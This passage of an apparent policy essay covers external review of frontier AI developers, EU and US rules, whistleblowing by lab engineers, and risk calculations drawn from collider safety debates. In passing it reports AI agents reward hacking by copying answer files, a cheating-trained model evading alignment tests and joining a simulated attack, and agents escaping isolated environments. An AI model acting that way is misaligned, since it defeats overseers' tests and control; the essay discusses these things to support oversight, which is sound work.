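A test of the finished model can also give the wrong answer. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in the model it had deliberately trained in environments that could reward cheating, even though that model was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An outsider who saw only the test results, and did not know how the model had been trained, would have had no reason to worry.

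Google's policy still focuses largely on release. Google assesses a new frontier model for dangerous abilities before first deploying it externally. If the model could help someone do harm, for instance by making weapons, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model, but not before using it internally. This is reasonable for misuse, since Google's staff are less likely than the public to include someone who wants to build a weapon. For models that can automate AI research, Google extends the requirement to high-risk internal use, but it can do the whole assessment itself.

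OpenAI has gone furthest in describing a role for outsiders at every stage. In September, it named four areas for outside assessors, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists them as safety cases, critical safeguards, dangerous abilities, and serious incidents of misalignment. The safety cases cover training and internal use as well as release. METR's agreement to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run fits this plan. But inviting assessors to examine a safety case doesn't commit OpenAI to waiting for their answer before it continues.

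### Four ways to set the date

Charnock and colleagues compare four methods for deciding when a developer's outside review should happen. They would prefer evaluators to stay at developers permanently, as inspectors do in some other industries. The US nuclear regulator, for example, keeps at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present. Most AI developers won't get a resident evaluator soon, so they will need one or more of the four methods in the meantime.

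Reviews held at the developer's discretion are the easiest to arrange, and they suit a first attempt. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring worked this way, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. But a company may invite reviewers when it expects good news and put them off when it doesn't. This can happen without any dishonesty, because when something is going wrong, everyone is too busy to host them.

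Scheduling reviews at regular intervals stops the company from putting them off indefinitely and lets reviewers check whether it has fixed the flaws they found last time. But a three-week review every quarter leaves ten weeks without outside review, and a company that changes its agents' tools weekly would make ten changes in that time. Staff also know the date in advance, so they can tidy their records and behave unusually well.

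**After defined events.** The two sides agree in advance which events call for a review. This directs scarce reviewers to the moments when risk has gone up. But most such events are visible only inside the company, which has to notice and report them. The two sides can also argue about whether a change was large enough to count, and an incident triggers a review only after something has gone wrong.

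An unannounced visit is the best way to see ordinary conditions, such as whether anyone reads the alerts on a Sunday. Inspectors of food factories and nuclear material use surprise visits for this reason. However, an AI company needs time to vet visitors, prepare laptops and arrange supervision, which ruins the surprise. It could do this once at the start of the year, so that only the date of the visit stays secret. Surprise also adds little when the evidence is hard to alter beforehand, as with the saved versions of a model.

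Charnock and colleagues recommend regular reviews, plus extra ones after important events, at least until evaluators can stay permanently. Brundage and colleagues would choose the method based on how fast things change, with periodic reviews for slow-moving matters such as a company's safety culture, event-triggered reviews for releases and serious incidents, and automatic monitoring for settings that change daily.

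Event triggers work better if nobody has to interpret them. "A major increase in capability" invites an argument, but a test score or an entry in a permissions log doesn't. The leading company that wants to give its agent access to its training computers could agree to call its reviewers when:

- the agent's score on an agreed hacking test is more than ten points above the forecast
- the agent gets internet access, a new password or key, or the right to change training code
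- the longest unsupervised run goes from 12 hours to more than 24
- someone switches off a monitor, or narrows what it covers, for more than an hour
- the monitor misses more than one in ten planted violations
- an agent leaves its restricted environment, even if it does no damage
- the company starts using a new model to train or test that model's successor

These numbers are only examples. Software could automatically notify the reviewers of the changes in permissions and monitoring, so the company couldn't forget to tell them. A call with the reviewers might be enough for a new password, while an escape would justify having them on site for a few days.

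The university group with the surprising hacking result needs only one trigger, which is a decision to publish.

### Europe

The clearest legal duty to use outside evaluators comes from the EU. Its AI Act has extra rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. A company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote it.

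The Code allows two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a similar model that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models saves time on small updates, but it depends on a judgement that developers can get wrong, since a model may resemble its predecessor in most tests yet be much better at hacking. The exception for when no evaluators are available is hard to avoid while there are so few of them. Companies could easily abuse it by starting their search two weeks before release, so the word "early" matters. A company that books its evaluators when training starts would struggle to claim later that none were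 available.

The Code has a role for outsiders after release too. METR's (2025) example of a safety policy based on the Code includes independent assessors in the monitoring of models already on the market.

Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. The Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so it provides much less guidance on a research model used only inside the company.

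### The American states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The law doesn't require them to use any third parties, so a company could probably comply by writing that it consults outsiders "as appropriate".

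The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. When frameworks are also loosely worded, such a fine may have little effect. It could even discourage firm promises, because skipping an outside review violates a company's framework only if the company promised one.

Companies can also keep their legal framework separate from their more ambitious promises. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for California's law and the EU Code, and that document only partly overlaps with its Preparedness Framework. Where legal requirements differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it will meet them in separate documents. A company might therefore break a promise made only in its voluntary policy without violating the framework that California can enforce.

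Under SB 53, large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Officials therefore get some information about unreleased models, but it comes from the developers themselves.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

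Illinois's SB 315 has the same requirement as California's law to explain the use of third parties, but it also requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance. The auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law, not whether its newest agent is safe. An auditor can find out whether a company kept a promise to test its monitor every month, but has very little to check if the company promised only to test it "when appropriate".

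An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by a state-approved private body some protection if they were later sued over harm. Companies that fear lawsuits might like this, but a lenient certifier could then sell them legal protection after only a superficial review. The 2025 text of AB 1405, another California bill, would require auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report auditors' misconduct there. This would help small developers that don't know which auditors to trust.

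States can also act after something goes wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may make other companies more careful, but suing doesn't itself uncover flaws before an agent finds them.

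### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can take a company to court merely for ignoring it.

The accord may still have had some effect. OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors, which ITPro took as an admission that political pressure had forced it to act. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thinks no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything. Both may be right, since a company can feel pressure to keep a public promise that no court would enforce. But thezvi also suspects OpenAI is using the accord to back away from Altman's pledge. If so, a weak accord could give companies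 a respectable way to retreat from a stronger promise.

### What no rule covers

None of these laws requires a developer to consult an outsider before it starts training a model or lets its own staff use one. The leading company could give its agent access to the training computers tomorrow. California would receive a summary of any risk assessment some weeks later, and an auditor in Illinois might look at the paperwork within the year. Under its firmer rule, Anthropic would bring in a reviewer only after the model was in use, and only if both of the rule's conditions held or the Trust asked. After an incident, a company may have to tell the authorities what happened, but it doesn't have to do as OpenAI did and let independent researchers read the transcripts.

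Many developers also fall outside the rules. SB 53's main duties don't apply to a company with $400 million in revenue, even if its model is as capable as a larger rival's. When Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published the safety policies they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither made that promise nor published a policy.

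The customer service firm with the refund chatbot has no duty to consult anyone and doesn't need one. The university group has no duty either, because its model is far below the European and Californian thresholds and it has almost no revenue. The group can legally publish its training method in six weeks without consulting anyone.

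## What an engineer can do without the company's decision

Suppose the team whose agent copied the answer file decides not to consult anyone outside, and one of its engineers thinks this is a mistake. She can raise her concern in several ways without the company's agreement, but she could lose her job for using some of them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and the company and the researchers still disagree about why.

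### The dismissals at OpenAI

In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read models' chains of thought. Jasmine Wang was a co-author. By summer 2026, people at several companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar one. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Balesni says he discussed his group's proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent it to Greenblatt with no company secrets in it.

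Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, in which Greenblatt took part. Korbak says he complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI says Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt wrote to each other on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time.

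On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks, the company began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

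Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies giving confidential information to reporters, and the three deny giving any to anyone outside OpenAI.

They also say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026) that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

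Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they did so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI referred to a "significant breach of trust" that the researchers' public letter didn't cover. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman later said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't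 the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself. OpenAI may have objected to how Wang used the access, but it hasn't explained what that use was.

OpenAI hasn't said which information the three mishandled, who received it, or which rules they broke. Neither side has published the messages with Greenblatt, and some of them may no longer exist.

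Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the three leaked a secret, used the wrong app without leaking anything, or lost their jobs because of their opinions. OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious, since it was investigating a leak and found that staff had been deleting messages to an outsider. Employers also often have legal reasons not to discuss individual staff. But a company that wanted to get rid of its critics could have made the same vague statements. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, though it was narrower than METR had proposed.

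### The effect on other staff

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, their former colleagues don't know what to avoid. Korbak says some are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak and Wang are in a dispute with the company, and nobody has measured the effect on staff. OpenAI says highly critical safety debates take place there every day and that it encourages them.

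The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and thezvi called this a key early test. OpenAI's November rules list the employees that Apollo may interview. The list makes things clearer for the staff on it, but it won't encourage anyone else to speak.

An engineer whose job includes talking to outsiders should ask for written confirmation of whom she may talk to, what about, and on which app. Disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a "basic security best practice", protect secrets if somebody steals her phone, but they also delete the evidence that she never shared any. It's safer to use a channel the company has approved and keep the messages.

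### Asking inside the company

The engineer with the worrying agent can first show the transcripts to a colleague, or to the company's safety team if it has one. Someone may have seen the same behaviour before and know how to fix the scoring program. The transcripts stay inside the company, and the main risk is that nobody acts on them. At OpenAI, the staff who saw agents using a message board in May didn't manage to warn the people who needed to know.

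An engineer should write to a named person who can stop the next training run. A specific request such as "The agent opened the answer file on two problems. Can someone check the scoring program before Monday's run?" is much easier to act on than "I'm worried about this model." The message also gives her a dated record. She should first check that this person is allowed to see the project, because otherwise the company may treat her question as a leak.

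If her manager ignores her, she can use a formal reporting channel. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, argues that internal channels are a major path for concerns. It cites data showing that about three-quarters of employees who received awards for reporting misconduct to the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first raised the problem at work. But these employees later went to the regulator, so the figure shows that insiders try internal channels without showing that those channels work.

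The channel may also lead to the wrong people. In December 2025 Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also defend the company if a complaint turned into a dispute. Most OpenAI staff have at-will contracts, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and they could lose valuable future payouts. California's SB 53 requires large developers to let safety staff report anonymously, but anonymity offers little protection if only five people have seen the transcripts.

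An engineer's last internal step is to write to the board. At OpenAI, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this condition when they allowed the company to restructure. If somebody has told an engineer at OpenAI that a delay would be too expensive, she can remind the directors of this condition when she writes to them.

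Going over managers' heads can still annoy them. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner says the company's human resources department officially warned him for sharing a memo about weak security with the board. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, but he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. This is his account, but it resembles the 2026 dispute closely enough that an engineer should be careful about sending even a harmless document outside the company.

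### A lawyer first

Before the engineer gives company information to anyone outside the company, she should talk to her own lawyer, because the company's lawyers represent the company. Her lawyer can read her contract, explain which reports the law protects, and keep the conversation confidential. She should ask her lawyer before copying any documents, since copying them could itself break the company's rules. A lawyer may be expensive, and probably can't tell her whether the agent is dangerous.

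AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, can put employees in touch with vetted lawyers and help them find funding. Psst.org, another non-profit, lets people deposit information and get help without becoming public whistleblowers, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

A lawyer is also useful when an engineer leaves the company. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Most people couldn't count on that much attention, so it's better to get legal advice before signing anything.

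### Asking an expert without revealing the project

AIWI's Third Opinion service, which was still available in July 2026, is for employees who don't know whether a worry is justified. The employee submits a question containing no confidential information through a tool that uses Tor to hide where it came from. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, AIWI and the employee then choose independent experts together, and AIWI contacts them and runs an anonymous exchange of questions and answers.

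*Launching Third Opinion* gives an example based on OpenAI's exit agreements. Without naming the company, an employee could have asked which terms are standard in Silicon Valley and which would be unacceptable or illegal. The engineer could ask in similarly general terms about coding agents that look for answer files.

She may be tempted to add details to get a better answer, such as the size of the model or an unusual test score. Few companies train the most capable agents, so these details could identify her employer. She should start with a general question and add a detail only if the expert says the answer depends on it.

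If the expert's answer worries her, she can take it back to her manager. "An independent expert thinks we should test this before continuing" may carry more weight than her own opinion. But saying this would also reveal that she has talked to someone outside the company, so before consulting the expert she should ask her lawyer whether the company's rules allow even a general question.

### Going to a regulator

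Reporting to a regulator reveals more than the other routes, because a regulator needs details. The engineer will probably have to name the company, describe the agent and explain why she thinks it is dangerous. The company may guess who reported it, and she can't withdraw the information if she turns out to be wrong. The regulator may also have nobody who understands the problem.

Reporting to officials can still be worthwhile. AIWI has collected six cases of named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other large technology companies. In one of them, an insider's reports to US regulators contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. These aren't a random sample, so an engineer can't use them to estimate how likely officials are to act on her own report.

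An engineer has the strongest case for going to a regulator when the danger is serious, the law covers it, and the people inside the company who could stop it have refused to. One copied answer file doesn't meet that standard, but an agent that has escaped onto the internet might, especially if managers have decided not to tell anybody.

### What the law protects

The protection depends on what she reports and whom she tells:

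| Law | What staff can report | Whom they can tell | Main gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act | Smaller dangers; employees whose work doesn't involve serious safety risks |
| EU Whistleblower Directive (in force) | Breaches of EU law in many areas, including the AI Act | The employer or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Dangers that don't break a law |
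| US federal law (in force) | Particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud | Depends on the law | Most warnings about AI safety |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending in Congress) | Substantial and specific danger to the public or national security; security weaknesses; violations of federal law | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer | Not yet law |

None of these makes it safe to give confidential transcripts to METR or an academic without permission. Even the pending federal bill covers only reports to the government and the employer. An engineer therefore has the least legal protection when showing the evidence to an outside expert, which would often be the most useful step technically.

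Sayidali and colleagues object that SB 53 sets its threshold for a catastrophic risk too high, at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who sees an agent hide its mistakes may reasonably worry long before she could argue that 50 people might die. Most other American states, though not New York, protect only reports that somebody has broken the law. European staff have a similar problem, because the AI Act has few provisions on research models used only inside a company, so a dangerous experiment with one might break no law.

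The federal bill would cover more. Staff would need only to reasonably believe there was a danger or violation, and companies couldn't force them into private arbitration. If a company retaliated, an employee could get her job back and twice her lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also protect former employees and contractors, but Congress hadn't passed it by November 2026, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, had tried to speed it through the Senate in late September.

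Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which lawmakers hope to pass by the end of 2026. The FRONTIER Act could affect California's existing protection. In September, one sponsor's office said the act would replace state laws on frontier AI safety, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A revised outline from 19 November would generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

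Retaliation would still be hard to prove under a better law. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. The federal bill might not have helped Balesni, Korbak and Wang either, because the known dispute is largely about contacts with outside researchers rather than with Congress, and OpenAI denies that safety concerns played any part in it.

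### Researchers with no employer

An independent researcher can usually talk to anyone she likes because she has no manager to overrule her, but she also has no colleagues to tell her if her idea has already been tried and failed. Suppose she thinks of a way to make agents much more capable on an ordinary computer, or reads a little-known paper that seems to describe one. She wants to warn safety researchers without helping everyone else build such agents.

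An engineer can spend a day searching for earlier work before she contacts anybody, and the search will settle many cases. The idea is probably not new, and people in the field may well say that somebody tried it and nothing interesting happened. An alarming paper may also look minor a few months later.

If she is still worried, she should talk to one person she trusts who knows the field and can keep a secret. She can begin with the general area and explain the method only if that person hasn't heard of anything similar. No one knows the whole field, so the method isn't necessarily new just because that person hasn't seen it before. Explaining it will take longer than she expects, because an idea that seems obvious to her may depend on months of thinking.

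She shouldn't post the idea first, even to ask whether it is dangerous. Suppose ten people independently have the same dangerous idea, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it's safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes it is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). This is called the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious person decides for everybody. If each of them also needed the approval of a friend who was wrong equally often, the chance would fall to about 10% (1 − 0.99^10). Friends tend to make the same mistakes, so talking to one would help less than this, but still a lot.

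When a paper is already public, it's better for an engineer to send the link privately to one or two safety researchers than to post it on a safety forum. A public paper can go unnoticed for years, and a warning from a respected researcher could make it popular. There is still a reasonable case for posting, since people who want more capable agents may find the paper anyway and a post could help others prepare. The researchers who receive the link can judge whether a wider warning would do any good.

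If she doesn't know anyone suitable, she can write publicly that she has an idea she would rather not publish, and see who offers to look at it. She should check who these people are, since the post may also attract people who want to use the idea. Writing to an AI company is riskier, because the company could use the idea itself. An academic or a non-profit usually has less to gain from using it, but may be too busy to reply.

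She could also test the idea herself on a small model. A failed test may stop her worrying, although some methods work only on larger models. If the test succeeds, she'll know the idea deserves attention, but she'll also have working code to protect. If the idea involves hacking or escaping restrictions, she should get advice before running anything.

If an idea would mainly make AI systems more capable and has little use for safety, sometimes the best thing an engineer can do is drop it without telling anybody. She won't get any credit, and she may never find out whether dropping it mattered. Nobody knows how often people have done this, because ideas dropped this way leave no record.

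A more ambitious researcher may want to develop the idea in secret and bring in safety experts once it looks close to human-level AI. By then she may have employees who expect to become rich or famous, and if the experts tell her to stop, those employees can take the method to another company. Asking for advice would be much easier before she hires anyone.

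## Weighing the decision: a calculation and rules of thumb

No law makes most developers consult an outsider, so they usually have to decide whether the benefit outweighs the burden. Courts have a formula for a similar question. In two American cases about tugboats and barges, Judge Learned Hand considered which precautions a reasonable owner would take, such as carrying a radio to hear storm warnings. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) gives the rule that lawyers drew from these cases, which is that an owner should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss.

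### A simple sum

To apply this rule to consultation, it helps to split the probability and the burden into parts. A developer should consult if:

q × d × a × L > C + w × D + k × K

The example values below are invented, for a company that is about to give an agent more freedom.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q | Chance that the system has a serious flaw the team missed | 2% |
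| d | Chance that outsiders find the flaw, if there is one | 30% |
| a | Chance that the company acts on the finding in time | 70% |
| L | Average loss if the flaw stays | $1 billion |
| C | Direct cost of the review | $0.5 million |
| w × D | Chance of a delay × its cost | 10% × $5 million |
| k × K | Chance of a leak × the harm it would do | 1% × $100 million |

The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.7 × $1 billion, or $4.2 million. The expected cost is $0.5 million + $0.5 million + $1 million, or $2 million, so the company should consult. L is an average because a flaw doesn't always lead to disaster. A flaw with a one-in-ten chance of causing $10 billion of damage would also count as $1 billion.

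If the chance that the company acts in time, a, drops to 30%, the benefit falls to $1.8 million and the review no longer pays for itself. This could happen even if the outsiders are just as good at finding flaws. The company may have called them two weeks before release instead of before training, or they may not have spoken to anyone who could stop the project. A company can fix both problems itself, which is easier than making outsiders better at finding flaws.

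The conclusion also reverses if the company counts only its own losses. If the company would bear a tenth of the damage, the review is worth $0.42 million to it, about a fifth of the review's cost.

A smaller consultation may return much more per dollar. Suppose a phone call about a general question costs $1,000 of staff time, discloses nothing and causes no delay, but has only a 1% chance of exposing the flaw. Its expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.7 × $1 billion, or $140,000. That is 140 times its cost, compared with about twice the cost for the full review. The call would still miss the flaw 99 times in 100, so it is a good first step but does not replace the review.

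The calculation leaves out some effects. Everyone may become less careful if the outside researchers find nothing, and the company may learn something about its next three systems from a flaw they do find.

### Where the sum breaks down

All these numbers are guesses. The team can't get d from the public record, for example, because nobody knows how many reviews have gone unpublished. Suppose the team thinks that q is between 1% and 4%, d between 15% and 60%, a between 50% and 90%, and L between $0.5 billion and $2 billion. The benefit then ranges from about $0.4 million to $43 million. A manager who doesn't want a review can choose numbers near the bottom of these ranges without saying anything clearly false.

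Judge Richard Posner did a similar calculation for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine on Long Island that smashes atomic nuclei together. A few people feared that it might destroy the Earth. Posner put the research benefits at $2.1 billion and the costs at $1.7 billion. He assumed a one-in-ten-million annual risk of human extinction for ten years, and valued the loss from extinction at $500 trillion. That added an expected loss of $500 million, so the total costs exceeded the benefits by $100 million.

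Johnson redid the calculation with slightly different guesses. He raised the research benefits from $250 million a year to $350 million and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. The collider's benefits now exceeded its costs by $1.1 billion. Posner had admitted that his own figure for the research benefits was arbitrary, so Johnson's was no less justified.

The dollar value placed on extinction can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Economists who study wages in dangerous jobs find that workers value their lives at around $5 million, which would put the loss of six billion people at $30 quadrillion. Johnson added all the years until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable and got nearly $4 septillion (a 4 followed by 24 zeros). If the loss is infinite, even a one-in-a-trillion risk outweighs any finite benefit.

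Irreversible harm causes a further problem. Averages make most sense for losses that people survive and learn from, since a company that makes a hundred such decisions can expect good and bad luck to roughly cancel out. After an extinction, there are no later decisions to offset the loss. The sum also leaves out the value of being able to decide later. A developer that holds back a model's weights for a month can still release them afterwards, and may have learned something by then.

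*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and that people have to use them when doing nothing is also a choice. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned of disaster.

The same work answers an objection known as Pascal's mugging, which is that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can block anything by claiming that it might end the world. It replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for AI in general but not for every project, since nobody has a plausible account of how, for example, a furniture shop's chatbot could cause such a disaster.

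The calculation is most useful for finding which guess decides the answer. If the review is worthwhile only when *a* is above a third, the team should stop arguing about the other numbers and ask who has the power to halt the project.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A developer may try to avoid all this by calculating that the risk is too small to matter. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe *if the argument behind it is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

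P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a team calculates that its agent has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping and doing enormous damage. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the team's argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 1%. The first part of the formula comes to just under one in a million. The second is 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million. The total is about eleven in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so doing the original calculation more precisely would barely change the total.

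The team's chance of being wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on them.

The mistake can be in the theory, in the model that applies it to the case, or in the arithmetic. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between four and eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. An AI team relies on a theory if it assumes that agents write down what they are planning. Its diagram of the agent's isolated environment is a model, which may leave out an escape route. The count of failed escape attempts is arithmetic, and a bug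 in the scoring program can make it wrong.

A flaw could also mean that the real risk is lower than the estimate. But an estimate of one in a million can be too high by at most one in a million, and it can be too low by far more, so allowing for a flaw nearly always raises a tiny estimate. It hardly changes an estimate of 10%.

Ord and colleagues recommend finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If it also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the two fail independently, both will fail only one time in a million. The risk from bad reasoning then falls from ten in a million to one in a hundred million. Outsiders who only check the team's argument can't provide this much reassurance, because they may accept its assumptions. They can provide more by testing the system in their own way.

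### The collider reviews

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to collide protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN's management asked for safety reviews in 2003 and 2008, and both found no danger.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) relied largely on evidence from cosmic rays, which are particles from space. More than 3 × 10^22 of them have hit the Earth with at least the LHC's collision energy. Each of the collider's two main detectors was expected to record about 10^17 collisions. The Earth had therefore already survived the equivalent of the LHC experiment about 100,000 times.

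The reviewers knew that this comparison has a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly through the Earth, while one made by the collider could be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked for stars dense enough to stop a fast one. They found eight white dwarfs, the remains of ordinary stars, that had survived.

They had two other arguments. Black holes this small should evaporate almost at once. Any that didn't would probably keep their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. All three arguments would have to fail before anyone was in danger, and Ord and colleagues consider them much stronger together than any one alone.

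CERN handled the conclusion less carefully. Johnson reports that Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance". The review based on their paper found "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then ruled out "any possibility" of danger, though the evidence hadn't changed. Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, and one of them, Mangano, was helping to judge his own work.

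CERN published the paper only after the committee had approved it. Seven weeks later an outside astrophysicist, Rainer Plaga, posted a critique and suggested raising the collider's energy in steps. Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days, shortly before the collider's planned start, but answered only some of his points.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, speaking at a conference, mentioned probabilities below 10^-40. Even with a one-in-a-billion chance that the safety argument was flawed, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be 10^-18, more than 10^22 times as large as the probabilities he mentioned.

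Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found such a flaw in RHIC's safety report five years after the collider began running. The report had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that collisions were harmless. But even if collisions often destroyed planets, anyone left to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

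For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw. The chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a number that low, and that the 2008 review shouldn't be treated as final.

The LHC has since run without disaster, but that doesn't settle the argument, because a machine with a one-in-a-million risk of disaster would almost certainly have run safely too. The physicists were probably right about the danger and too confident about how well they had proved it. AI developers have less excuse for such confidence, since they don't have billions of years of evidence about how a new agent behaves. Within days, OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to isolate them.

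### When several teams could take the same step

The unilateralist's curse can affect companies and university groups as well as lone researchers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, assume that everyone wants to do good. Each team estimates the value of a step with random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If each has a chance p of wrongly approving a harmful step, the chance that at least one of N teams takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five teams and p = 10%, the chance is 41%.

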